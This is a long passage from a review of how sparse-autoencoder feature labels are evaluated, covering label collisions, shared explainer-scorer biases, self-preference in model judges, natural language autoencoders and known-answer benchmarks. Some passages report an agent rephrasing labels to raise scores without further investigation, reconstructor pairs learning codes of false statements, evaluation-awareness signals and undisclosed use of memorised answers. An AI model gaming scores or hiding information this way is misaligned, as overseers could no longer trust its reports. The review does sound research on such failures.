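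The questionnaire was internally consistent, with reliabilities of at least 0.93, but its results barely correlated with the other measures. Across the five traits, self-reports correlated on average at 0.09 with the human ratings and 0.13 with the model judges' ratings, while the human and model ratings correlated at 0.51 with each other. Even within the questionnaire, responses to direct statements and short scenarios were unrelated (−0.07 on average). Most of the individual estimates are imprecise because there were only 25 models. For responsiveness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.46.

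Contreras uses the name "multitrait-multimethod matrix" for a different comparison, between the new questionnaire and a standard human personality test. The two cover different traits and both rely on self-report, so comparing them can't show whether different methods agree on the same trait. The ratings of behaviour are a better template for a study of labels, which could also use hundreds of features instead of 25 objects.

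### One label for many features

A more basic check needs no scorer, because it only involves counting how often a label occurs. McCann did this for labels that human experts had written for features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and calls the sharing of a label "descriptive collision". The 722 features had 235 distinct labels between them, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" occurred 101 times. (The paper gives 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, which makes 747, and the single duplicate it mentions doesn't account for the difference.)

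The labels are distributed very unevenly. More than half occur only once, while the ten most common cover 38.9% of the features. A label covers 3.07 features on average, but that average gives the rarest label as much weight as a common one such as "plural nouns". The label of a randomly chosen feature covers at least 20 features on average.

McCann summarises the sharing in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to identify the feature. Averaging over all N features gives

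remaining uncertainty = Σ (n/N) × log₂ n

where the sum runs over the distinct labels. With four features, two of them labelled "plural nouns" and the others with labels of their own, the remaining uncertainty is (2/4) × 1 = 0.5 bits out of 2. For the 722 features it is 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The labels therefore supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%.

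The label "Plural nouns" alone accounts for (101/722) × log₂ 101 = 0.93 of the 2.85 bits, or about a third, so the result reflects this one popular label more than the typical label.

### When sharing a label is correct

The features came from circuits, so they aren't a random sample of either model's features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for features that help a model choose between forms such as "has" and "have". They compared pairs of texts such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees", which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice of verb. Any method like this will find many features that respond to singular or plural nouns, so the 82.1% figure is a poor guide to how often labels repeat in a whole dictionary.

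Many of the shared labels may also be right. In both models, Marks and colleagues found that features in a range of layers detect whether a noun is singular or plural, and that later features promote the matching verb form. If several layers represent the same information, "plural nouns" could be the best short description of a feature in each. McCann acknowledges this possibility and leaves separating harmless from harmful sharing to later work.

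Location can't explain all of it, though. The 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 sites (a site is one component of one layer), an average of between five and six per site. Even if each of the 18 were really a pair of matching sites, one in each model, the average would be nearly three. Ten features labelled "she" all come from one site, as do nine labelled "he".

The experts' notes show that some of these features differ. Among the notes on features labelled "plural nouns", one mentions algebra, another scientific contexts and another several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have notes containing words such as "mostly" or "except". McCann counted only the short labels, so some of the information missing from them was available in the notes. Showing the note and the feature's location beside the label would be an easy improvement.

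*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) helps explain how features with the same label can differ. The researchers compare features by their directions, their activations and their effects on the output. They prove that two features can match perfectly in direction but never be active together, or match perfectly in activation but not at all in direction. Suppose one autoencoder has a single feature for plural nouns, and another splits it into one feature for scientific texts and one for all other texts, both with the original direction. If the scientific feature accounts for 36% of the original's squared activation, its activation similarity to the original is √0.36 = 0.6, and that of the other new feature is √0.64 = 0.8. The activation similarity between the two new features is 0 because they are never active together.

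Labelling both of these features "plural nouns" would hide a difference that matters for monitoring, because a person watching only the scientific feature would miss every plural noun elsewhere. The difference doesn't matter for steering, since both features have the same direction and adding it to the activations has the same result. A shared label may help someone searching for everything a model represents about plural nouns, because all 101 features would appear under one name.

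McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often as human ones, but hasn't tested this. Counting only identical labels might suggest the opposite. For example, GPT-4o mini labeled a Gemma 2 2B feature on Neuronpedia "the plural form of nouns", which means the same as "plural nouns" but would count as a different label. A fair comparison would have to group labels by meaning, and van der Ben and colleagues' results suggest that embeddings would do this unreliably.

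### Scoring how well a label discriminates

McCann argues that detection scores can't reveal collisions, where two features share a label, and proves that two such features must get the same score if their activity on the test texts is the same. The proof is correct but covers an extreme case, because the test can't separate features that behave identically on every text, whatever their labels. When the features behave differently, detection can expose a shared label if the negatives for one include texts that activate only the other.

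One of the paper's two remedies is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This takes almost no computation but is too crude to be useful. If 101 features share a label, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.009. If two share it, the score becomes 0.475 even when the label is exactly right for both, which is below chance if the score is balanced accuracy. The result also depends on how many features people have labelled, so labelling a second model would lower the scores of labels for the first. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by changing "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural".

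The other remedy, discrimination scoring, is much better. For a feature f, researchers first find the k features whose sets of activating texts are most similar to f's, measured by the Jaccard index. For each neighbour g, they draw m pairs of texts, one that activates f but not g and one that activates g but not f. Given f's label, the scorer estimates the probability that each text activates f. The score is the share of pairs in which the text that activates f gets the higher probability, averaged over the neighbours.

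For the people-and-animals feature, one pair might be "The farmers waited" and "The tractors rusted". The label "plural nouns" fits both equally well, so it should score about 0.5 against this neighbour, while "plural nouns for people and animals" should score close to 1. In the invented matrix, the model's ratings for A's label would probably do only slightly better than chance, since they follow B's activations almost as closely as A's. The formula should count a tie as half a success. It currently counts a tie as a failure, so a scorer that gave every text the same probability would get 0 instead of 0.5.

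McCann suggests using eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, and estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score. That estimate seems too high, because 32 pairs contain only 64 texts, fewer than the 200 per feature in Paulo and colleagues' detection tests. Most of the extra work would be finding the neighbours and the texts that separate them, which requires recorded activations but no scorer.

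Discrimination scoring resembles the hard-negative tests described earlier, because texts that activate a similar feature are a kind of hard negative. Its advantage is that a failure shows which other feature the label also fits, which helps in rewriting the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues also treat a label's ability to distinguish its feature from similar ones as stronger evidence than accurate predictions on ordinary positive and negative examples. However, McCann's paper proposes the score but doesn't test it on any labels, so its reliability is unknown.

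The score can only be as informative as the choice of neighbours. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about people's traits, noting that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art but should also be distinguished from leadership. Choosing neighbours by shared activity can miss closely related features. The two split features in the earlier example have the same direction and label, but they are never active on the same text, so their Jaccard index is 0 and the test would not compare them. Researchers could catch such cases by also choosing neighbours with similar directions or labels.

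## When models both write and judge the labels

Even a discrimination test with well-chosen neighbours needs a scorer to read the label. The scorer is usually a language model similar to the explainer, and often the same one, as in the studies by Bills and colleagues and by Paulo and colleagues. When they are the same model, they share the same knowledge, wording habits and weaknesses, so a label might score well partly because the same model wrote and read it.

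### What counts as circular

Circularity is agreement between explainer and scorer that comes from what they share rather than from the feature. A scorer's verdict is entirely circular if it would be the same for a completely different feature with the same label. For example, a model asked whether "references and citations in academic writing" sounds like a good label, without being shown any activations, would give the same verdict whatever the feature was.

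In simulation, detection and fuzzing, researchers compare the scorer's answers with recorded activations, so these methods are not entirely circular even when the same model writes and scores the labels. Suppose a model mislabels a legal-contracts feature as "cooking recipes", and a copy of that model scores the label. The scorer will predict that the feature activates on recipes, but in the recordings it does not, so the label will fail.

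A score measures how well one particular model can predict the feature from the label. Users usually want to know whether the label is accurate in its ordinary meaning, so that a person or a different model could rely on it. The score can be a misleading guide to this, depending on what the explainer and scorer have in common.

### What explainer and scorer can share

The mildest problem arises when the labeler and the scorer share a gap in understanding text. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the research programme SPAR, checked labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on tokens ending in "u", but its label described short substrings. Language models often miss spelling patterns because they process tokens rather than letters. If the scorer has the same weakness, the correct label won't help it much, so the vague label will score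 almost as well. A shared gap is more likely to lower a good label's score than to give a wrong label a high one.

Wording is a more serious problem, because the scorer may interpret a phrase differently from a person. For example, an explainer might write "transitional language" for a feature active on "however" and "nevertheless". A scorer trained on similar text might associate the phrase with exactly those words and predict the activations well, while a person might expect the feature to respond to "next" and "in conclusion" too. The high score would be correct for that scorer but would overstate how useful the label is to other readers.

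The danger grows when researchers train explainers on a scorer's ratings or use them to select labels, as Choi and colleagues did. Suppose an explainer writes 25 equally accurate labels for a feature, and the scorer's quirks shift each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 25 will score about 0.10 above their average, although it is no more accurate. Retesting that label on new texts won't remove the part of this gain that comes from how the scorer responds to the wording. In one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, an automated labelling agent rephrased a label 45 times for a gain of about 2% without investigating the feature any further.

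Sharing is strongest when a judge compares a label with another model's label without checking the activations. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to write a label from a feature's decoder direction alone, using Neuronpedia labels as training data. They then asked a model judge whether the labels for new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. For the largest version, the judge found agreement on 52.3% of one random set of features and 56.1% of another whose reference labels had passed stricter checks. For the smallest version, agreement was as low as 3.9% in a late layer.

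If Neuronpedia's labels regularly left out conditions such as "after don't or won't", the new model would learn to leave them out too, and the judge would count that as agreement. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. Agreement is still some evidence of correctness, because the reference labels came from activating texts and the new labels came from directions. Agreement on unseen features shows that the directions contain some of the same information as the texts, but it can't reveal consistent errors in the reference labels.

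### Why agreement can exceed accuracy

A simple model shows how much shared errors can inflate agreement. Suppose two raters judge whether texts activate a feature, and each is wrong on a share q of them. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the raters always make the same mistakes. Both are wrong on a share q² + ρq(1 − q) of the texts. They disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so

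agreement = 1 − 2q(1 − q)(1 − ρ)

If both raters are right 80% of the time, q is 0.2:

| Correlation of errors | Agreement | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Accuracy implied if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 14% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Someone who saw 84% agreement and assumed the raters' errors were unrelated would conclude that each rater was about 91% accurate. Comparing either rater's answers with the recorded activations would give the true accuracy, 80%, in every row.

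Adding more judges only partly solves the problem. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of k judges has an error variance of σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. Five judges reduce the variance to a fifth if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 60% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can bring the variance below half of σ².

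### Crossing explainers with scorers

To find out whether a model scores its own labels unusually highly, researchers can have two models label the same features and then have each model score both sets of labels on the same texts. These results are invented:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by A | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Labels by B | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The own-model advantage is the average for models scoring their own labels minus the average for models scoring each other's:

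½(0.82 + 0.79) − ½(0.74 + 0.73) = 0.07

If A simply wrote better labels, both scores in its row would rise by the same amount, and if it were simply a better scorer, both scores in its column would. Neither change would affect the 0.07.

Several things besides shared errors could produce an advantage. A might write detailed labels that only A is capable enough to apply. If A's labels scored 0.82 with A and 0.68 with B, while B's labels scored 0.75 with both, the advantage would also be 0.07, but all of it would come from B's trouble with A's labels. B might also be too weak in Korean to apply A's accurate labels for Korean features. The test could be at fault if each explainer had already been given some of the texts that its own copy used for scoring. A confidence interval calculated across features would show whether chance is a plausible explanation.

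An advantage of zero wouldn't rule out shared errors either. If A and B learned the same misreading from similar training data, it would affect all four scores. Adding scorers from other model families helps, and human scorers differ most from A and B. Suppose people who predict activations from the same labels score 0.65 with A's labels and 0.70 with B's. Scorer A's higher score with A's labels would then seem to reflect something about A rather than better labels, and B's labels would be the better choice for human users.

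Researchers can also ask a third model to paraphrase every label. If the advantage falls from 0.07 to 0.02, most of it probably came from the labels' wording. A paraphrase can lose detail and lower all four scores, so the change in the advantage matters more than the change in the scores.

Researchers have run only parts of these designs on feature labels, and no published study appears to have run the full crossed design. Chen's comparison of simulators used only GPT-4's labels, so it covers one row of the table. Jev scored higher with these labels than GPT-4 did, so any own-model advantage was too small to outweigh the other differences between the two models. Van der Ben and colleagues cover one column, with Gemini Flash scoring both its own labels and GPT-4o mini's. They also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase labels, but to measure reliability rather than an own-model advantage. Bouchacourt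 and Brison had medical experts predict activations, but from only one model's labels.

### Do model judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have studied self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, much more on other judging tasks. A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge's verdicts with the combined verdict of three other models. Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases, but the three other models preferred them in 54.5%, so there was no sign of self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points too often in one comparison. The excess fell to 7.2 points after another model rewrote all the answers in the same style, which suggests that much of it came from wording.

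A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the replacement, its original vote is no evidence of self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.6% and other models' wrong answers slightly more. Some judges, including several large Qwen models, still favoured their own answers.

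Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference bias persists even when a program can check the answer. Judges decided whether code would pass particular tests, and the researchers counted how often the judges wrongly passed failing code. Eight of the twelve judges were significantly more lenient with their own code than with code from unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code. That ratio is probably so large because GPT-5 rarely made the mistake with other models' code, as its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were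 statistically significant. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it, as the model of correlated errors predicts.

Some judges are biased against their own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, asked 20 models to choose between answers of about equal quality, and compared each model's choices when one answer was its own with its choices when neither was. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Answers counted as equal in quality if two further models gave them similar scores. Those two models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, so some of the measured bias could reflect real differences in quality.

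The dispute is therefore mostly about how large self-preference is. Earlier estimates were often much too high, but some self-preference remains under better controls, and its size and direction depend on the judge and the task. None of these studies used feature labels. In a detection test, the scorer doesn't choose between labels, and researchers check its answers against activations, so a bias toward its own style can't directly raise the score. Self-preference is a greater concern when a model rates or ranks labels.

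### Expert labels and a model scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne's main experiment raises a related question about whether a model's scores favour labels it wrote. They compared three sets of labels for 27 of the Gemma features. Human interpretability researchers wrote one set, using Neuronpedia to try out prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the other two, one through the delphi library and the other as an agent that could run its own experiments. Haiku also scored the labels.

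| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

(The 82% and 84% in the post's summary are averages over all three scores, so they aren't comparable with the experts' 58% for detection.)

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were better but harder for the scorer to use. The experts tried to cover weaker activations and exceptions, which made their labels more complicated. For one feature, delphi's label was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. A reader who applied the longer label correctly would accept every text that fits the shorter one, and would lose points only where the extra phrases appeared without activating the feature. Such texts should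 be rare, so most of the drop probably came from how Haiku applied the label. The embedding scores, which don't require a model to follow the label's conditions, were also nearly equal, though they are a weak guide to quality.

Alternatively, many of the experts' labels may really have been worse at predicting activations. The claim that they were better rests on criteria the researchers chose, some of which have little to do with detection. One expert wrote that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. This may describe the feature's effect well, but a scorer can't tell from it which texts activate the feature, and it scored 55% against 85.5% for delphi's label. A correct description of weak activations should also help on a test that includes them.

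Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the autoencoder limits how well any label can do, because some features have no simple description. That could explain why all labels score lower on some features, but not why the experts' labels scored 27 points below delphi's on the same features. The result doesn't establish an own-model advantage, because Haiku was the only scorer. Having all three sets scored by a different model and by people who hadn't written any of the labels would help decide between the explanations.

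### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders are a particularly hard case because the writer and the reader start as copies of the subject model and then train together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) calls the writer the verbalizer and the reader the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives the full list of activations on one token, h, in place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor produces its own list, ĥ, from this text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, using reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor recover h.

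The two copies produced nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained them on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had read pieces of text and guessed what a language model would need to represent at the end of each. After this stage, reconstructions typically accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised the figure to 60–80%.

This procedure isn't entirely circular either, because the target is a real activation. But it doesn't require the text to be true, and the pair could in principle develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by altering the text. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relied mostly on meaning rather than exact wording.

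A paraphrase wouldn't expose a code made of false statements, however, because it would preserve them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small experiments with artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructions came to depend on false statements. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained on the verbalizer's text, the share of statements that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23 in the parts of the text that carried a code, while true statements continued to matter. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to the crossed design for descriptions of activations, though it changed only the reconstructor and used artificial data.

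Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, using a DeepSeek model as an independent reader. Seeing only the descriptions, the reader answered questions about the original texts with 79–86% accuracy and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain information that an unrelated model can use. Yet over 75% of the descriptions' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name, and the description correctly mentioned a real name but invented several wrong ones.

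As Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, the descriptions became more informative but less accurate. Fraser-Taliente's team had also found many false claims, but the rate stayed roughly constant during training. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes instead of trusting individual details.

In a more extreme test, the forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B in the usual way, except that it asked Claude to make every statement in the initial descriptions false. The reconstructions accounted for 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal version, although 99.3% of the claims were implausible. This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and other work had found that the paragraph about the last word contributes most to the reconstruction.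 Training discouraged useless text much more effectively than false text. When the post added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description in another run, training soon removed it, since a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation.

### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the criterion itself. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good without the second part, or with a false account of the activation's purpose. In practice, changing the second part may change the reconstruction, but the score then depends on how the words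 change it, not on whether they are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar distinction and cites an early system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, which Chalnev took to show mainly "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

Fraser-Taliente's team found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This does not settle the objection, because the difference was noisy and deleting false claims related to the text's topic did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and that true claims are closer on average. All these claims were also about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

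The better evidence for the descriptions comes from tests outside the training loop, which could have failed whatever the reconstruction score was. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the team replaced the rabbit-related words in a description with mouse-related ones and used the reconstructor to turn the change into a steering direction. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In an auditing exercise, agents with access to an autoencoder worked out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did, without seeing its training data.

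Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check. The team found that descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations referred to testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use. These references became more frequent when the team steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and tended to become rarer when prompts were more realistic. As Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that represented only how artificial a prompt looks would probably change in the same way. They propose separating the words that identify an activation from those that explain its role, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it.

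## Tests against features whose meaning is known

Nobody knows the correct labels for a real model's features, so researchers can't check an explainer's labels against them. They can instead test the same explainer and scorer on components whose correct descriptions they already know. For example, if a component detects road transport and the explainer labels it "ground transport", the label is too broad, and a perfect score would show that the scorer failed to detect the error. Such tests evaluate the labelling procedure, not any particular label, so their relevance to unknown features depends on how closely the known components resemble those features.

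The final-layer neurons of an image classifier, which each correspond to one class, are one source of answers. Researchers also use three others:

| Source of the answer | What it secures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built to follow a written description | The description comes first, so it is right unless something went wrong in building the function. | The functions are simpler than most learned features. |
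| Texts or images generated from a label | The input contains the concept, whatever the network does with it. | The feature's correct label remains unknown. |
| Published analyses by experts | The components come from real trained models. | The experts may be wrong, and a language model may have read their paper. |

### Functions built from a description

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built over 2,000 functions for *FIND* and had language models describe them, whereas OpenAI's 2023 project used only 19 artificial neuron puzzles. Most of the functions work on numbers or strings of letters, but 200 imitate neurons. Each of these takes a word and uses Vicuna-13B, an open language model, to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the word is associated with a concept, or with either of two concepts. For the single-concept functions, words that people had linked to the concept averaged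 0.85 and words linked to other concepts averaged 0.08, so these functions match their intended concepts well but not perfectly.

GPT-4 then worked as an agent, choosing its own words to test. For the concept "road transport", it found high values for "car", "bus" and "motorcycle", low values for "boat" and "helicopter", and 0.13 for "train". Its final description, "ground transportation vehicles", was too broad because it covers trains, even though the agent's own result for "train" was a counterexample.

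The scoring would probably not catch this. A fine-tuned copy of Vicuna reads the description and picks the matching example out of three, two of which come from other functions. If the alternatives are "Athena" and "skiing", "ground transportation" works as well as "road transport". The results for string functions also suggest that the test is lenient. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82, compared with 0.33 for guessing, but the code it wrote for the same functions succeeded only 23% of the time. Programming errors may explain some of that gap. Other functions follow a rule with an exception, such as giving the capital of every country outside South America. Only two of the ten test items come from the exceptional region, so a description that omits the exception can still score 0.8.

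The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately by its creators' standards, but its main difficulty with the neuron-like functions was finding any word that produced a high value. On these it scored 0.56 when it chose its own starting words, often ones like "apple" and "dog", and 0.89 when the researchers gave it ten words to start with, two of them relevant. People who label real features avoid this problem by recording activations on millions of tokens, so the lower score is too pessimistic a guide to their work.

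A newer benchmark uses small neural networks whose components have known functions. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 networks that began as short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. Earlier researchers had converted the programs into transformers, the type of network behind language models, then retrained the transformers so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept its function. The 163 components are either attention heads, which move information between tokens, or feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Checking a description of a component raises the same problems as checking a feature's label, although these components aren't features in the sense used so far.

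The best of four models put 79% of the components in the right one of five categories, and the weakest, Qwen3 Coder, got 67%. These scores are less impressive when compared with a simple rule. Answering "aggregator" for every attention head and "mapper" for every feed-forward block would probably be right 64% of the time, without running an experiment. This assumes that the benchmark's 43 attention heads are the same components as the 43 in the categories "aggregator" and "router", which the matching counts suggest. The written descriptions were a harder test, with a best score of 0.59 out of 1 and 0.25 for Qwen. Two model judges marked each description and the researchers kept the lower mark, partly to limit self-preference. These marks agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.76).

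Artificial data can also be much larger. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from over 16,000 known directions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, so researchers can check which directions an autoencoder recovers. But the directions are random and have no meaning to describe in words, so researchers can't use them to test whether a label is right. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this data to validate three other measures of autoencoder quality, none of which scores labels.

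### Inputs built to contain a concept

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels for neurons in image-recognition networks by giving each label to an image generator. The test then compares the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on a control set of photographs. The main score is an AUC, which here is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control image does. *FADE* later based its clarity measure on the same probability.

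Kopf and colleagues first tried the method on final-layer neurons in four networks. The correct class names scored 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen ones scored 0.44 to 0.49. This is a useful check that the generated images work, but it is easy to pass because a random class is usually unrelated to the correct one. Generated images also activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class did.

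In the hidden layers, where the correct labels are unknown, a low score can come from a poor label or from the image generator. The labelling method MILAN averaged 0.65 or less on every network, but its labels included "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. The method INVERT had some of the highest AUCs, but it chooses its labels by maximising AUC.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) adapts the test to language models by generating texts instead of images. Each feature gets five labels, and the best of the five averaged 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. With labels written for other features, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average over all five labels was 0.65 for the real ones and 0.52 for the replacements. Choosing the best of five raises even wrong labels well above 0.5, so the fair comparison for the 0.85 is the replacements' best-of-five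 score of 0.65.

Researchers still use the image version. *LINE* (2026) evaluates its labels this way, although its procedure for finding labels also generates images of candidate concepts. This introduces circularity through a shared image generator rather than a shared language model. If a neuron responds to some quirk of generated images, that could be mistaken for a response to the concept both when the label is chosen and when it is tested.

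### Published expert analyses

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, took their reference answers from six published studies of circuits in real language models. The best known study examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Experts had identified the attention heads responsible and grouped them by function. "Name mover" heads, for example, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Each of the six circuits has 8 to 64 components in two to seven groups.

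An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studied one component at a time. It could look up which tokens a head attends to, see which words the head's output favours, and replace that output with the head's output on a different sentence. After each round it wrote several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. A one-shot baseline used the same model but wrote its description from a fixed set of results. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

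GPT-5 acted as judge, choosing the expert description that best matched each description, first for single components and then for whole groups. A third measure compared Claude's groups with the experts' groups without a judge. The agent and the one-shot baseline did about equally well, and both came fairly close to the experts without consistently matching them.

Some of this success was easy. In a circuit for comparing years, the experts put all eight attention heads in one group and all four feed-forward blocks in the other, so sorting by type reproduces their grouping exactly. In a circuit for tracking which object is in which box, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a judge that always chose that group would be right for 62.5% of the heads.

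The experts' labels can also be wrong. One study described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia 160M as a "previous-token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The original label concerned one kind of sentence, where the head may attend to the previous token more often, but it is a poor description of the head in general.

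The 40 heads in the box-tracking circuit provide stronger evidence, because the researchers tested them on the task itself. According to the published label, these "value fetcher" heads attend to the correct object and copy it. Over 500 examples, one head attended most to the correct object 90% of the time, another did so only 2% of the time, and 28 of the 40 did so less than half the time. An explainer that described one of these heads accurately could therefore score lower on agreement with the experts than one that repeated the group's label.

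Comparing final answers also ignores how the explainer reached them. When Claude's agent studied a name mover head, it tried sentences about companies instead of people and reported that the head no longer worked. The one-shot baseline couldn't run such a test, but the agent got no credit for running it. The problem is clearer in 31 of Khan and colleagues' artificial tasks, where Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, was as accurate as their own structured agent at saying what each network did (0.767 for both). Yet Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Working from examples alone doesn't reveal what an individual component does, and it wouldn't help with a feature whose role isn't obvious from the examples.

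### Memory and the noise test

The most serious problem is that the models may have learned the answers in training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences without running any experiments. It listed all three name mover heads by layer and number, along with every head in several other groups. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit. The agent's descriptions can begin with the head's number, so a judge that had learned the circuit could match such a description to the right group from the number alone.

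Memorisation was hard to notice because Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, seldom used the published terms, and made mistakes in its answers. Guessing can also produce an answer close to the published one. Claude said it didn't know the box-tracking study, but it still outlined a procedure much like the one in the study.

To see whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the researchers mixed the results with scrambled ones:

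(1 − α) × original result + α × scrambled result

For attention, scrambling assigns the same weights to the tokens in a random order. α sets the degree of scrambling, from none at 0 to complete at 1. On the "Mary and John" task, accuracy hardly changed between α = 0.5 and 0.7 but fell substantially for both systems above 0.7, so they were not simply repeating the published answers.

That stability might come from memory, but an explainer could also have recovered the pattern from the noise. Suppose a head gives 0.85 of its attention to the correct name and 0.05 to each of three other words. At α = 0.6, a single sentence is often misleading because the scrambled peak can land on a wrong word, giving it 0.53 against 0.37 for the correct name. But if the scrambling differs from sentence to sentence, the correct name averages 0.49 over many sentences and each other word averages 0.17. At α =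 0.9, the averages are 0.31 and 0.23, which are much harder to tell apart with ten sentences.

The fall above 0.7 doesn't rule out memory either. Claude might remember that a head is a name mover, report it when the results agree, and drop it when they look like nonsense. Its accuracy would then depend on the experiments even though the label came from memory. A better control is a circuit that the model can't have read about. Khan and colleagues left the "Mary and John" task out of their benchmark for this reason.

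### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies. They measure how far each swap moves the model's next-token probabilities, then average the two results to get the distance between the heads.

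A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

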